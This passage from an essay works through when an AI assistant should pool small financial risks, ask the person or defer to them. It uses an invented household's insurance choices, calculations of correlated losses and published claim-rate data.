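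There is also evidence that people become more careful as stakes rise. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a 1980 study in which the economist Hans Binswanger offered farmers in India lotteries with some prizes larger than a month's income. Nearly all were somewhat risk averse, and they became more so as the stakes increased. A fixed weight on losses doesn't explain that change. Neither study followed households to see whether caution had kept them from ruin.

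An assistant can override a person's loss aversion without removing much protection only if it makes sure that losses won't take the person below the floor. If it doesn't know where the floor is, the person's refusal may be its only warning that a gamble could take them below it.

### When to pool, ask or defer

The assistant must ask before overriding a person's loss aversion, unless the choices are small, their combined worst result would leave the person above the floor, and the person has not yet given an instruction.

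1. Keep a choice out of the pool if its loss could take the person to the floor, either alone or together with other losses from the same cause. Explain the risk to the person and, where there is a safer option, use it until they decide.
2. Ask before pooling if the person's savings, debts or coming bills are unknown, or if the estimated odds are untested. Treat a refusal as a possible sign of a hidden floor or a wrong estimate until the answers rule this out.
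3. Count only gains that this person will receive. Ignore other customers' gains unless a fund will compensate the losers in time.
4. For the remaining small choices, ask the person once about the whole policy. Tell them the average gain, the chance of an overall loss and the worst result. If they agree, pool the choices.
5. If they don't answer, pool only while all the open choices could go wrong together without taking them to the floor.
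6. If they understand the package and still refuse, defer to them. Tell them roughly what the refusal costs each year, and raise it again only if their circumstances change.
7. Start again from the first step after any large bill, fall in income or unexpected loss. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that after a bad result the assistant should state how likely it was and ask, "Do you still want us to make decisions like these?"

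## One household's decisions worked through

This example shows how the tests work together for an invented household with $13,000 in cash. The household must keep $4,000 for the mortgage and other bills due before the next payday, so it can lose up to $9,000. The earlier calculations counted reaching the floor as ruin, but here only falling below it counts, because exactly $4,000 still covers the bills. The household's assistant proposes four changes for the coming year. All figures in the table are invented.

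| Change | Saving | Possible loss | Average gain | Value if losses count 2.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher car deductible | $150 | 6% chance of $1,500 | $60 | −$62 |
| Higher home deductible | $260 | 4% chance of $4,000 | $100 | −$124 |
| Cheaper health plan | $900 | 15% chance of $3,500 | $375 | −$210 |
| No income protection | $400 | 4% chance of $6,000 | $160 | −$176 |

Together, the four changes gain the household $695 a year on average. A householder who weighed losses as Samuelson's colleague did, and who judged each change separately, would refuse all four.

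### Which losses together break through the floor

No single loss exceeds $9,000, so an assistant that checks the changes one at a time will find nothing wrong. The savings come as lower premiums spread over the year, so a loss in January would come before most of them. The assistant should therefore leave the savings out when it adds up the possible losses.

| Losses in the same year | Total | Cash left |
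|---|---|---|
| Car and lost pay | $7,500 | $5,500 |
| Home and health | $7,500 | $5,500 |
| Car, home and health | $9,000 | $4,000 |
| Health and lost pay | $9,500 | $3,500 |
| Home and lost pay | $10,000 | $3,000 |

The household falls below its floor only when lost pay coincides with the home loss or the health loss. If the risks are independent, the yearly chance is:

0.04 × (1 − 0.96 × 0.85) = 0.74%

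The household could also face a common shock, such as a storm that damages the house and injures an earner. In this example, a shock has a 4 per cent chance of happening each year, and each of the four losses has a 60 per cent chance in a year with a shock. The losses must be rarer in years without a shock to keep their overall chances the same as in the first table. The chance of lost pay in a year without a shock is (0.04 − 0.04 × 0.6)/0.96, or about 1.7 per cent. The same calculation gives 1.7 per cent for the home loss and 13.1 per cent for the health loss.

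In a shock year, the chance of falling below the floor is 0.6 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4), or about 50 per cent. In other years it is about 0.24 per cent. Weighting the two by how often each kind of year occurs gives 2.25 per cent a year, three times the figure for independent risks. Shock years account for nine-tenths of that 2.25 per cent. If the household restores its cash to $13,000 every January, the chance of falling below the floor in at least one of ten years is about 20 per cent, compared with 7 per cent if the risks are independent.

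The average gain is $695 in both calculations, so an assistant that compared only averages would not notice the shock. The timing of the savings matters less. If all $1,710 arrived before the first loss, the yearly chance with the shock would still be 1.57 per cent.

### Three assistants

The first assistant copies the householder's reaction to each change and refuses all four. The second pools the changes and accepts all four because the total is favourable. The third accepts three changes but keeps the income protection.

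| Result, with the shock | Refuses all | Accepts all four | Keeps income protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly gain | $0 | $695 | $535 |
| Chance of a worse year than with no changes | 0% | 19% | 21% |
| Largest possible loss, before savings | $0 | $15,000 | $9,000 |
| Chance of falling below the floor in a year | 0% | 2.25% | 0% |
| Chance over ten years, with cash restored | 0% | 20% | 0% |

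Keeping income protection lowers the household's average gain by $160 and prevents any fall below the floor within a year. The only other way to prevent this is to give up both the higher home deductible and the cheaper health plan, which would cost $475.

An assistant that looked only at the chance of coming out behind, in the second row of the table, would wrongly favor accepting all four changes. That option has the lower chance because the $400 saved on income protection turns a year with only a car claim into a small gain. But it also has by far the worst possible result, which would use up all the household's cash and leave it $2,000 in debt.

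The $160 gain is worth having only if falling below the floor would do little further harm. If the risks are independent, that harm would have to exceed about $21,700 to cancel the gain, but with the shock, $7,100 is enough. A household that would miss a mortgage payment and have to borrow at a high rate might put the harm above or below $7,100, but an assistant that assumed independence would wrongly ask whether it exceeded $21,700.

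The first assistant is safe, but it gives up $5,350 over ten years compared with the third. A loss-averse householder might still prefer it. On the 2.5 scale, the third assistant's three changes are worth about minus $220 if the householder scores one year's total, but about $4,500 if the householder scores a single ten-year total. Under the rule for pooling, asking or deferring, the assistant should describe the whole policy and let the householder decide.

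The third column leaves no margin, because car, home and health losses in the same year would use exactly $9,000. With the shock, the yearly chance of this is 0.87 per cent. A household that wants more than $4,000 left can keep its old car deductible too, which costs another $60 a year on average and leaves at least $5,500.

### When the answer changes

The next table varies the household's cash and keeps the floor at $4,000. It gives the yearly chance of falling below it.

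| Cash | All four changes, independent | All four, with the shock | Income protection kept, with the shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9,000 | 4.77% | 5.06% | 2.28% |
| $11,000 | 1.51% | 3.31% | 1.65% |
| $13,000 | 0.74% | 2.25% | 0% |
| $14,000 | 0.07% | 1.57% | 0% |
| $16,000 | 0.02% | 0.87% | 0% |
| $19,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose the household accepts a 1 per cent yearly chance. An assistant that assumes the losses are independent would approve all four changes once the household has $11,500. With the shock included, the household needs $15,500, which is $2,500 more than it has. Saving the $160 a year from dropping income protection would take almost sixteen years to make up the $2,500.

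With $9,000 in cash, even the third assistant takes too much risk. The household should keep its old home deductible as well. The car and health changes can cost at most $5,000 together, which is exactly what the household can spare, and they still gain it $435 a year on average.

Savings also fall after a loss. If the household pays a $3,500 health bill and starts the next year with $9,500, the three changes that were safe at $13,000 have a 1.65 per cent chance of taking its savings below the floor. The ten-year figures leave out this risk because they are calculated as if the household rebuilt its cash every year.

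The strength of the shock matters a great deal for a household with $13,000. This comparison holds the yearly chance of a shock at 4 per cent and, as before, leaves the overall chance of each loss unchanged.

| Chance of each loss in a shock | Yearly chance of falling below the floor, all four changes | Further harm that would cancel the $160 |
|---|---|---|
| No shock | 0.74% | $21,700 |
| 20% | 0.85% | $18,800 |
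| 40% | 1.41% | $11,300 |
| 60% | 2.25% | $7,100 |
| 80% | 3.18% | $5,000 |
| 100% | 4.00% | $4,000 |

The total passes 1 per cent when each loss has about a 27 per cent chance in a shock. Even a shock that comes only once a century raises the yearly figure to 1.1 per cent if it gives each loss a 60 per cent chance.

### Checking the claim rates

The 6 per cent chance of a car claim is realistic for collisions. Verisk's *2024 Executive Insights* (2024) gives 4.5 collision claims a year for every hundred insured cars, and the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Collision coverage* (2025) gives 5.9 for recent models. Some claims are too small to cost the household the full $1,500, so the average extra cost would be about $1,400, based on the institute's breakdown of 2024 claims by size.

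The change looks worse if the higher deductible also applies to comprehensive cover, which pays for theft, hail and similar damage. Verisk puts those claims at 6.4 per hundred cars, which would bring the combined claim rate to about 11 per cent, above the 10 per cent at which losing $1,500 per claim cancels the $150 saving. But comprehensive claims average only about $2,200, so more of them would cost the household less than the full $1,500.

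The invented 4 per cent annual claim rate for the house is too low. Czajkowski and Harms (2026), in *Examining Homeowner Property Insurance Market Dynamics*, count 71.2 paid claims per 1,000 policies in 2024, or 7.1 per cent. At that rate, if every claim cost the household $4,000, the higher deductible would lose $25 a year on average instead of gaining $100.

Whether the change gains or loses money depends on where the household lives. The rate was 4.6 per cent in the Northeast, where the change would gain about $77, and 9.0 per cent in the Southeast, where it would lose about $100. These figures somewhat understate the change's value because small claims would cost less than $4,000. Using a rate of 7.1 per cent raises the chance that all four changes take the household below its floor only from 2.25 to 2.29 per cent, because most of that chance comes from the shock.

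The health figures are harder to check, because surveys report what people paid under their existing plans, not how much more they would have paid under a cheaper one. The Health Care Cost Institute's *ESI Enrollees Paid $853 on Average Out-of-Pocket for Health Care in 2020* reports that 6 per cent of people in employers' plans paid more than $3,000 in 2020. A 15 per cent chance of an extra $3,500 therefore looks high for one person. In a family of three, if each person's costs were independent, the chance that at least one of them paid more than $3,000 would be about 17 per cent.

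The $900 saving is also more plausible for family cover than for single cover. In KFF's *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026), workers pay an average of $7,471 a year towards family cover, but $6,211 in high-deductible plans that qualify for a health savings account. Workers with single cover pay an average of only $1,672, so few of them could save $900.

The invented figures for income protection fit neither long-term nor short-term disability cover, the two main kinds. The Society of Actuaries Research Institute (2025) found 4.03 claims a year per 1,000 people in employers' long-term disability schemes, about a tenth of the assumed 4 per cent. Sedgwick, which administers claims for employers, reports a short-term disability rate of 10.8 in 2024, apparently per hundred workers.

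The size of the loss differs as well. Milliman's *2025 US Group Disability Market Survey Summary* gives average yearly premiums of about $225 a person for short-term cover and $292 for long-term cover, so the invented $400 saving is plausible for someone who drops most of both. At 4.03 long-term claims per 1,000 people, insurers collect roughly $72,500 in long-term premiums for each claim. Even if much of that goes on costs and profit, the typical claim must be far larger than $6,000. A long disability would then take the household below its floor without any other loss, so the case for keeping the cover is stronger than it is under the invented figures.

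### Checking the cash and the shock

This household has more cash than most. In the 2025 survey behind the Federal Reserve's *Savings and Investments*, 38 per cent of American adults said they could cover a $5,000 expense from savings alone, and half could not cover one of $2,000. For that half, the home loss, the health loss or the lost pay would be too much by itself. The assistant could consider at most the car deductible, which would save them an average of $60 a year.

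The household may also need the $9,000 for other bills. The Federal Reserve's *Economic Hardships* reports that 59 per cent of adults had a major unexpected expense in the previous twelve months. The most common were vehicle repairs, at 30 per cent, followed by house or appliance repairs and medical costs. The median cost for each of these three was between $1,000 and $1,999.

There is less evidence about the shock. The JPMorgan Chase Institute's *The Monthly Stress-Test on Family Finances* (2017) found a correlation of only 0.1 between swings in a family's income and spending within the same month. Yet the Institute also estimates that a fall in income and a jump in spending hit a family in the same month about once every five years. Its *Weathering Volatility 2.0* calculates that a family needs about six weeks' take-home pay to get through such a month, and that 65 per cent of families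 have less. For the invented household, $9,000 would be enough if take-home pay were no more than $78,000 a year.

Those events are much more frequent than the invented shock and usually milder, so they can't confirm its 4 per cent chance. But a low correlation wouldn't make the household safe. In the invented case, home loss and lost pay have a correlation of 0.34. If the assistant accepts all four changes, the household still has a 1.2 per cent yearly chance of falling below the floor when the shock is weakened enough to reduce that correlation to 0.1.

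The checks also show how little it would take to upset the plan that keeps only the income protection. Any one of the following would give that plan roughly a 0.9 per cent yearly chance of taking the household below its floor:

- The household pays for a $1,500 repair early in the year.
- The income policy leaves the first $2,000 of lost pay uncovered because of a waiting period.
- The cheaper health plan adds up to $4,000 in a bad year instead of $3,500. This could happen, since KFF found that some plans cap a worker's yearly costs at $2,000 or less and others at more than $6,000.

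The household can protect itself against all three at once by also keeping its old home deductible. Its largest loss would then be $1,500 for the car, $4,000 for health, $2,000 in pay and $1,500 for the repair, which adds up to exactly the $9,000 it can spare. On the invented figures, keeping it costs another $100 a year, but at the national claim rate it may cost nothing.
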